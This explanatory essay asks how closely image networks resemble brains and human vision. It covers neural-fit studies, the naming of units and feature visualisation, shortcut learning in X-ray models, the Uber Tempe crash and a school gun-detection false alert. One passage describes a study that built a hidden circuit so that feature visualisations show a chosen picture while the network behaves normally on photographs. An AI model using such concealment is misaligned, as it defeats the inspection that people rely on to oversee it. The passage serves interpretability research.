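For some years after AlexNet, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting IT neurons. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this relationship has reversed. The fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, then declined among more accurate networks. The same thing happened in a second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different parts of natural pictures. Of the hundreds of networks in that comparison, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

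Linsley and colleagues think that the most accurate networks rely on different parts of a picture than people do. They had people mark the regions that mattered for recognising an object, and compared these with the regions that most affected each network's answer. An adversarially trained network matched people best, and more accurate networks matched less well. Some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Training networks to rely on the regions people had marked improved their fit to IT neurons, so greater accuracy does not have to mean a worse fit.

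It is more certain that the improvement stopped than how large the decline was. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) cites another study from 2025 in which the fit to neurons levelled off with more training data, while agreement with human behaviour kept improving. Whether the fit declines or levels off, we can't expect a network to be more brain-like because it is newer or more accurate.

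### Running the prediction backwards

The usual score measures how well a formula can predict the responses of IT neurons from a network's units. It doesn't reveal whether the network also has units unrelated to those responses, because the formula can give them a weight of zero. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore predicted each network unit from the recorded neurons. Networks that explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses often contained units that could not be predicted from the neurons.

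According to InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), the work has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and used 1,320 pictures of ten familiar things, such as a bear, a chair and a face, plus 300 more in styles such as line drawing. Electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons, so a unit might seem unpredictable because the sample missed the relevant neurons. But Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry when they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, so sampling probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

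The units whose activity could be predicted from neurons were also relevant to behaviour. Mineault adds that adversarially trained networks did better on the reverse test, and suggests that ordinary networks contain many brittle features that brains lack. This fits the finding that people recognised model metamers more easily when they came from adversarially trained networks.

### An illusion in monkeys, people and networks

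After someone watches steady motion for a while, a stationary object can appear shifted in the opposite direction. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes how Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University used this illusion to compare people, monkeys and networks. People reported the shift. In monkeys, the position the researchers read from activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex moved in the same direction, although the picture had not changed. Standard image networks showed no such shift.

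This evidence does not depend on text produced by a model. However, a standard image network keeps no record of the previous picture and its weights are fixed after training, so it must respond identically to an identical image. The result shows that such networks lack a process that brains have, and networks with some form of memory might behave differently. A network's answer would also be steadier than a person's in this case.

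### What the brain comparisons can establish

In 2022, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that high scores on such comparisons had led researchers to overrate deep networks as models of human vision. Natural photographs mix many cues, so a network that uses texture might predict activity in a brain that uses shape, as in the example of the cat. Bowers and colleagues wanted experiments that change one cue at a time, and pointed out that networks fail to reproduce many findings from such psychology experiments.

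The article drew 29 published replies. Tal Golan and colleagues objected that the failures of particular networks don't count against the whole approach, because researchers can use deep networks to state and test many hypotheses. James DiCarlo and colleagues defended shared tests for models that take images as input. In response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks would play a role in future models of vision, but still disagreed with many of the critics about how to judge how closely networks resemble human vision.

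The critics are right that rejecting one network doesn't rule out the next, but a hypothetical better network doesn't help anyone predict what an existing one will do. The reverse test and the control experiments also support the main complaint by Bowers and colleagues, since both revealed differences that ordinary prediction scores had not.

### The case for convergence

Networks trained separately on different data come to organise things in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they do so because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If so, brains might be approaching it too, and human expectations should transfer better as networks improve.

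Huh and colleagues' main evidence compares vision models with language models. They took pictures with captions and used a vision model's activity to find each picture's ten nearest neighbours, and a language model's activity to find each caption's. If a lighthouse picture and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, the pair scores 0.2. The average score rose as models became larger and more capable. It reached only about 0.16, but chance would give about 0.01 with roughly a thousand pairs. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and a perfect 1 was mostly noise or a real difference.

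Later work has strengthened the case. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the similarities between vision and language models reflect fine distinctions that people also make. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers computed, for each word, the vector in a model's internal activity that most increased its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately aligned a language model's vectors with those of a vision model. The researchers also rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to image patches in a vision-language model. This made the model name a different object, but only in the region where they had added the vector.

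In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly by asking a language model and a multimodal model to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they found 66 dimensions that explained the choices. Many were easy to interpret, and the dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The evidence is impressive, but the dimensions were inferred from the models' answers rather than measured inside the networks. A model could group a fox with a wolf for human-like reasons and still fail to notice if either animal had a fifth leg.

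Some similarity between models doesn't come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a scale where 1 means identical organisation. Trained models scored 0.612 with one another, but models with random weights scored 0.864, so much of the similarity can come from shared architecture. The result covers only language models, and it can't explain why a particular picture and its caption have the same neighbours.

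Mineault offers a way to reconcile convergence with the reverse test. Networks and brains may share a few dimensions along which their activity varies a lot, while networks also have many others along which it varies little. These low-variance dimensions barely affect measures of overall similarity. We can therefore expect a good network to group everyday objects much as people do, but measured similarity gives us little reason to expect human-like answers to silhouettes, perturbed pictures or animals with extra legs.

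### How units get their names

Researchers also examine units one at a time. In a convolutional network, a unit's activity shows how strongly the picture matches a pattern set by its filter and the layers before it. The simplest way to find that pattern is to run many photographs through the network and see which ones activate the unit most. If the top nine all show dogs, people will probably call the unit a dog neuron.

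Feature visualisation makes a picture for the unit instead. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activity, much as in the search for a fooling image. In symbols, it looks for

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activity, R(x) is large for pictures with unnatural fine noise, and λ sets how much that counts. The program may also shift or rotate the picture slightly at each step, so that the result doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert made the method popular in 2017 with pictures full of eyes, snouts, arches and feathers.

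Nine photographs of dogs on grass don't show whether the unit responds to dogs or to grass. A synthetic visualisation with muzzles and no grass suggests that the unit responds to muzzles, but it is still only a picture that produces very high activity, and a person has to decide what it shows.

The name "dog neuron" suggests that high activity means a dog is present, that any dog will produce high activity, and that the network uses the unit to recognise dogs. But a unit that responds only to poodles would meet the first condition and not the second, and even if a unit met both, later layers might not use its output.

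### Can people predict a unit's activity?

If a visualisation explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021 with units from Inception V1, a convolutional network that Google introduced in 2014. People saw pictures that strongly raised or lowered a unit's activity, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time when the example pictures were synthetic visualisations and 92% of the time when they were natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

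The visualisations helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. Of the two new photographs, one produced very high activity and the other very low, so a person could often answer correctly by picking the one that looked more like the examples, without knowing which part of it mattered.

Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people learned from example images what caused a unit's activity. They placed a square over a photograph in two different positions and asked which position changed the unit's activity more. A person who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads should expect a square over the head to change its activity more than one over the lawn. People were right 60% of the time from the photograph alone, 68% when they also saw synthetic visualisations, and 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, including natural photographs. The examples raised accuracy by only six to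 eight percentage points, and the synthetic ones had no clear advantage.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues applied the simpler test to 767 units from nine image networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict, and no newer network did better than Inception V1. When they made the choice harder by using new photographs that produced less extreme activity, people's accuracy dropped. The high scores in the original task therefore depended partly on using the pictures that a unit's name was most likely to fit. As with the fooling images, people can do well on an easy choice with only a vague idea of the answer.

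### A name that fits only the strongest responses

A unit's name can pass the usual check and still mislead. In a made-up example, a network is shown 100,000 photographs, 5,000 of which contain a dog, and one unit's activity ranges from 0 to 10. The nine photographs that activate it most all show dogs, and a visualisation of the unit contains dark noses surrounded by brown fur.

| Activity | Photographs | With a dog | Share with a dog |
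|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| 4 to 8 | 9,900 | 2,970 | 30% |
| Below 4 | 90,000 | 1,932 | 2% |

The name "dog neuron" fits very well when the neuron's activity is above 8. But an engineer who reads an activity of 6 as a sign of a dog will be wrong about seven times in ten, because most photographs in the middle row show bears, brown rugs and teddy bears. Low activity doesn't rule out a dog either, since only 98 of the 5,000 dog photographs, about 2%, produced an activity above 8.

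The unit's name is still somewhat informative when activity is moderate. Dogs appear in 30% of the photographs in that range but only 5% of the whole collection, so a dog is six times as likely there. A more accurate description would be that the unit responds to brown fur, most strongly around a dark nose.

Later layers also receive the unit's moderate activity. If the next layer multiplies that activity by 0.5 when it computes a score for "dog", the dog picture that the unit was named for, with an activity of 9, adds 4.5 to the score. A rug with an activity of 6 adds 3, two thirds as much. Other units may outweigh the rug's contribution, but someone who knows only the unit's name has no reason to look for it.

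Similar cases occur in real networks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with the politician, and a Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These weaker responses are to related things, but anyone who took moderate activity as proof that a passage was about the Titanic would sometimes pick out one about a different ship.

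### The same name in a network and a brain

The name "face-selective" raises a similar problem, and it also suggests that the unit works like a known part of the brain. The fusiform face area is a region of human cortex that responds more to faces than to other things. Researchers find it by showing people standard sets of faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used the same pictures to look for network units that responded more to faces than to every other category, and for units that responded most to bodies or scenes. They found such units in every trained design they tested.

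A unit can pass this test by responding only to faces, or by responding to nearly everything but slightly more to faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty therefore compared responses to 515 natural pictures that eight people had seen in a brain scanner. After correction for noise, the responses of one person's face area typically correlated at 0.98 with those of another's. The face-selective units in the network closest to the brain fell 0.32 short of this agreement. The shortfall was 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes.

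Brain scans average over very large numbers of neurons, which probably makes people's brains look more alike than they would if single neurons were compared. But the researchers also averaged over the network's units, and the gap grew when they compared patterns across many units. The gap also remained when they changed the threshold for selectivity or used a different set of pictures to find the units.

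They then predicted the brain responses with the usual linear formula, first from all the units in a layer and then without the category-selective ones. Removing these units made little difference, and predictions from them alone were less accurate than those from the full layer. So a network can help predict responses in the face area even if its face-selective units are not the reason. Someone who hears that a network has "face cells like ours" will expect a much closer resemblance than these results support.

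### When the method supplies the meaning

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis made so many comparisons that, by chance, it found places in the fish where activity seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

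If someone tests 4,000 units for a preference for dogs and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, about 200 units will qualify even if none has a real preference. Dipani and Ratan Murty guarded against this with a far stricter threshold and a second set of pictures. None of their 20 untrained networks had units that qualified for faces, bodies and scenes. When they relaxed the threshold, some units in untrained networks qualified, but their preferences did not hold consistently on new pictures. A researcher who looks only at a unit's top nine photographs before naming it has made neither check.

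Researchers can also design a network to produce misleading visualisations. Because visualisations look different from photographs, Robert Geirhos and colleagues were able to add a small circuit in 2023 that detected which kind of picture the network was processing. The circuit passed on the unit's normal activity for a photograph, but during feature visualisation it passed on the activity of another part of the network, which responded most strongly to a picture the researchers had chosen. The visualisation then showed that picture, although the network's behaviour on photographs was practically unchanged.

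A developer would have to add such a circuit deliberately, so the risk is mainly for people who inspect networks they didn't build. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker version of the problem in an ordinary network. Through much of the network, visualisations for a class activated quite different units than photographs of the same class did. A visualisation that excites a unit through different units than photographs do may be a poor guide to how that unit responds to a normal dog. They also proved that, without strong assumptions about what a network computes, a visualisation can't guarantee a correct account of how a unit behaves on other inputs.

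Visualisations can still be informative, since Borowski's participants did far better with them than by guessing. But a convincing picture needs to be checked on ordinary photographs before anyone relies on it.

### What changing a unit adds

If a unit is highly active when an image contains a dog, that shows a correlation. To find out whether the network uses the unit, researchers can set its activity to zero or raise it and see how the output changes. David Bau and colleagues did this in 2020 with a convolutional network that recognised scenes. The units that mattered most for "ski resort" included ones that responded to snow, mountain tops and houses. When the researchers switched off four of these units, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With 20 switched off, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy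 over all scenes dropped by less than one percentage point.

Here the units' names fit their effects, since snow and mountain tops are sensible evidence for a ski resort. The test also showed that the network could hardly recognise the scene without these few units, whereas a person who could no longer make out snow might still recognise the resort by its ski lift.

In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues switched off units in image classifiers and found that those with a strong preference for one class, such as cats, mattered no more to overall accuracy than units with no obvious preference. Bau and colleagues measured the effect on particular classes, which may explain part of the difference between the two findings. Researchers who examine only the units that are easy to name can still miss much of what a network does.

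Intervention can also distinguish learned features (patterns of activity that a second program extracts from a model) that look identical by the usual methods. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the workings of language models, gives an example with the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features were both active on the word "green", responded most strongly to similar examples and favoured green-related words in the output. The article reports that features this similar often have different effects on the model's behaviour, a difference that labelling both "green" would hide.

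Switching a unit off may have no effect even if the network was using it, because other units may do the same job. Setting its activity to zero may also put the network into a state that no photograph produces, and the resulting errors may not show what the unit normally does. Results are easier to interpret when researchers change the activity only slightly or set it to a value the unit reaches on real pictures.

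### Are most neurons easy to name?

For years, many researchers thought that single neurons were the wrong units to name, because one neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the standard example, a neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so a name based on cats would not describe its response to cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

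In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued against it. Cammarata now thinks Inception V1's later layers looked more tangled than necessary because of problems in its design and weak tools for studying it. In a network with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activity. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these poles had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs.

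On this account, many apparently mixed neurons had gradually extended what they first detected. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but a short name would still be unreliable, because someone told that this was an "iy" neuron probably wouldn't predict its response to the full phrase.

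The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and how weak a neuron's responses can be and still be included. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. The image results are hard to compare with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found newer networks no easier to interpret than Inception V1. Cammarata studied networks with specific design changes and judged the neurons with better tools, whereas Zimmermann's participants had to predict activity from a few pictures. A specialist who can study a neuron at length may understand it well even if most people learn little from the pictures that activate it most.

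In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions in a later Qwen model. They gave a second model a written description of a neuron and asked it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy alternative, as random labels were in the fooling-image experiments, so the figure doesn't show how well a description distinguishes the Titanic from other ships. In a harder task, the second model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity word by word. Putting these values back after the neuron was switched off repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.

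They also found that weak activity mattered less than its frequency might suggest. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main groups of neurons for each piece of text raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If image networks behave the same way, the middle range in the dog example may do less harm than the table implies. However, an average can hide larger effects on unusual inputs, which are often where people most need to predict what a model will do.

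The result also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if its error was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed at any moment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone trying to explain a single answer from a larger model would therefore have more neurons to follow.

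A neuron's effect on the output can be a better guide to naming it than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) describes a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that pushed the output towards "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

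In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are less tangled than researchers had thought, although a neuron that contributes one concept at a time could still contribute different ones on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap's work and most of Cammarata's recent figures concern text, so the percentages may not hold for neurons that process pictures.

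They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these mostly represented related concepts. A "Paris neuron" may be aptly named and still be only one of many that contribute to an answer about France. Similarly, finding an aptly named dog neuron in an image network would not show that the network uses that neuron to recognise dogs, or that the network will recognise the next dog.

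## Evidence from medical and deployed systems

A hospital that buys a network for reading X-rays can seldom inspect the network's units, so it has to rely on accuracy figures, often from images that someone else collected. Networks that do well in one hospital have often done worse in another, whereas we expect a radiologist who is good at diagnosing pneumonia to be good at it in both. Networks have also found information in medical images that specialists don't normally look for.

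### How an X-ray model can learn the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on new patients. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray that shows signs of pneumonia than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

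| Trained on pictures from | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The networks scored lower elsewhere in all five comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in three. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the tests there could easily have missed a real drop.

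The network trained at both hospitals seems much the best only when it is tested on a mixture of their images. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. It did better on the mixture because it could use an image's source to help predict pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it.

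Suppose a program ignores the lungs and simply gives every Mount Sinai picture the higher score. It ranks a pair correctly if the picture with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both come from the same hospital, it has to guess, and is right half the time:

AUC ≈ 0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

When Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the test images, it scored 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network scored on its own patients.

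A network can learn this rule only if it can identify the hospital from the picture. One trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the pictures from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place near the edge of the picture to show left and right. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH picture were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Scanners, image processing and file compression can all leave traces across a whole picture.

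Training depends only on getting the label right, so a network can improve by raising its pneumonia score for any X-ray that looks like it came from Mount Sinai. To test whether networks learn this way, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The disease was no easier to detect, so the higher score must have come largely from telling the hospitals apart. The drop in Indiana is less certain because there were so few cases there.

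Training and using a network in a single hospital does not remove the risk. Another network identified whether X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, without an error in 6,254 X-rays. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's X-rays with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the X-rays by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a network could have used the type of scanner as a clue to the disease.

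### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. They trained hundreds of versions because the original developers had published instructions rather than finished models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

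The usual training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 without it came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the sources also distinguished X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it. Nobody planned this shortcut, unlike the snow in the earlier example of huskies and wolves, which researchers had deliberately put in the pictures.

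The networks did well on new X-rays from the sources they were trained on but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same drop. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so it was not simply due to patients whose lungs looked normal. Networks trained only on X-rays from the Valencia region also did badly on those from the original sources.

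DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers of two X-rays, one with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Both changes were larger than those from at least 99% of random swaps of the same size. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These examples show that irrelevant details could greatly change the network's prediction, but not how often they decided it. The networks also responded to the lungs, so they had probably learned some real signs of the disease.

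Testing at another hospital catches only shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. If COVID-19 was more common among men at both the original and new hospitals, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example, the chest tubes that doctors use to treat collapsed lungs. The tubes are easy to spot in an X-ray, and a network that has learned to detect them might score well in every hospital yet miss patients who haven't been treated.

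Later studies suggest that the problem persists, though it varies between collections. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues found that the AUC of a COVID-19 network fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that were each trained to detect one possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in a popular public collection, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but one of the three came from the same Spanish project as DeGrave's COVID-19 images, so a collection can pass these two checks and still contain other shortcuts.

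More data does not reliably fix these problems, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out. The paper presents a program that checks large collections of X-rays for such problems before anyone trains a network on them. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply X-rays of both sick and healthy patients, which would make the hospital a much less useful clue to whether a patient is sick.

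### What networks can read that people overlook

The same sensitivity to faint patterns can make a network better than we expect. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can identify a patient's race from medical images, including X-rays, although radiologists have no established way of doing this.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes such results as surprising because racial categories are imprecise. The researchers trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions, which makes sense because the heart changes with age and differs between men and women. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks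 were inferring race from other characteristics that are more common in some groups than others. This does not settle how networks predict race from X-rays, but it is a reason to check for indirect inference before concluding that race itself is visible in the body.

Similarly, several networks have distinguished men from women using retinal photographs, which eye specialists don't normally try to do.

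| Method | Pictures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network, 2018 | Photographs from two large collections | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues' network, 2021 | Photographs from UK Biobank, a health research project | 0.93 |
| Munk and colleagues' network, 2021 | Photographs of a mixed group of patients | 0.80 |
| Munk and colleagues' network, 2021 | Three-dimensional scans of a mixed group of patients | 0.90 |
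| Features that people can measure | Photographs of young adults | 0.78 |

Two years after Ryan Poplin and colleagues published the first of these results, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had replicated it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) then came close to replicating it. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network in that study was right 86.5% of the time on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of the time on photographs from elsewhere. A clue found only in UK Biobank can't explain the second figure, though it might explain part of the drop. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) showed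 that the ability to predict sex extends to ordinary clinical patients but is weaker there.

People can detect some of this information too. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which researchers measured the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the paths of blood vessels. Women tended to have a more oval disc, for example. A simple formula based on such measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. The networks may use the same differences, others that nobody has identified, or both. Korot's network relied heavily on the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, while Munk's work suggested that the optic disc was important, so it isn't clear that they used the same features.

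These clues can be useful or harmful depending on the task, as can the faint patterns in ordinary photographs that predict labels but that people don't notice. A hospital that leaves race and sex out of the data it gives a network can't assume that the network's answers are independent of them. Someone told that a network "looks at the lungs" would not expect that its answers might depend on the patient's race, because a radiologist doesn't learn a patient's race from looking at the lungs.

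### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a second-by-second account. The car used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so its failure was not purely one of image recognition.

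The system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored the earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
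| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but each time the system changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path. Even when a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, the system got the direction wrong because it expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It never labelled her as a pedestrian. A driver who mistook a distant shape first for a car and then for a bicycle would normally still know that it had been moving across the road. We take this ability for granted, so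 we would hardly think to ask whether a system that "sees a bicycle" has it.

Uber's braking rules then made matters worse. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to prevent needless emergency stops. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the system only planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alarm. From about 45 miles an hour, a car limited to the permitted braking needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it travels in just over two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could therefore have been early enough.

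The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator looked down at the bottom of the centre console, where the operator had a phone, from six seconds before impact until about one second before it. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and supervision, and found that turning off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking removed a safeguard. Other contributing factors were weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross the road there while impaired by drugs.

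The car detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, so it would be misleading to say that it "didn't see" Herzberg. Much of what went wrong afterwards followed from rules that engineers had written. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

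### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating Doritos with three friends after football practice. According to the students' lawsuit, eight police officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four students (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). They found no weapon.

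The usual description of the error, that the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun, may be too simple. A report by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in the Banner, found that the alert was based on the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, near hip or pocket level. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. Tests using clear photographs of crisp packets might therefore never reproduce the mistake.

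The software caused the false alert, but a principal's report led to the police response. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The inspector general found that enlarging the picture on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

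People who reviewed the alert also disagreed about it. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's staff checked the alert before forwarding it, but the school system's reviewers dismissed it within two minutes. We can't tell from this how most people would have judged the same footage.

The inspector general found no racial bias, explaining that the software considers moving objects, not race. Allen is Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The explanation doesn't rule out bias, because software that ignores race could still raise more false alerts about some groups than others. A better check would compare how often the software raises false alerts about students of different races.

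### What incidents can show

According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Someone told this would expect about nine in ten such alerts to involve a gun. Matthews reports that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools over two years required a call to the police. The forwarded alerts may have had different scores, and some involved replica weapons, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the score is the actual probability of a gun.

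The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false. That could be true even if the software classified almost every object correctly, because guns are much rarer than harmless objects. Suppose cameras film a million harmless objects in people's hands each day, and the software mistakes one in 100,000 for a gun. It would raise ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If one real gun appeared each year and the software detected it, more than 99.9% of its alerts would be false, although it had classified 99.999% of the harmless objects correctly. The share of alerts that are false matters more to the staff who receive them, but an engineer comparing two detectors needs to know the share of harmless objects each classifies correctly and the share of real guns each misses.

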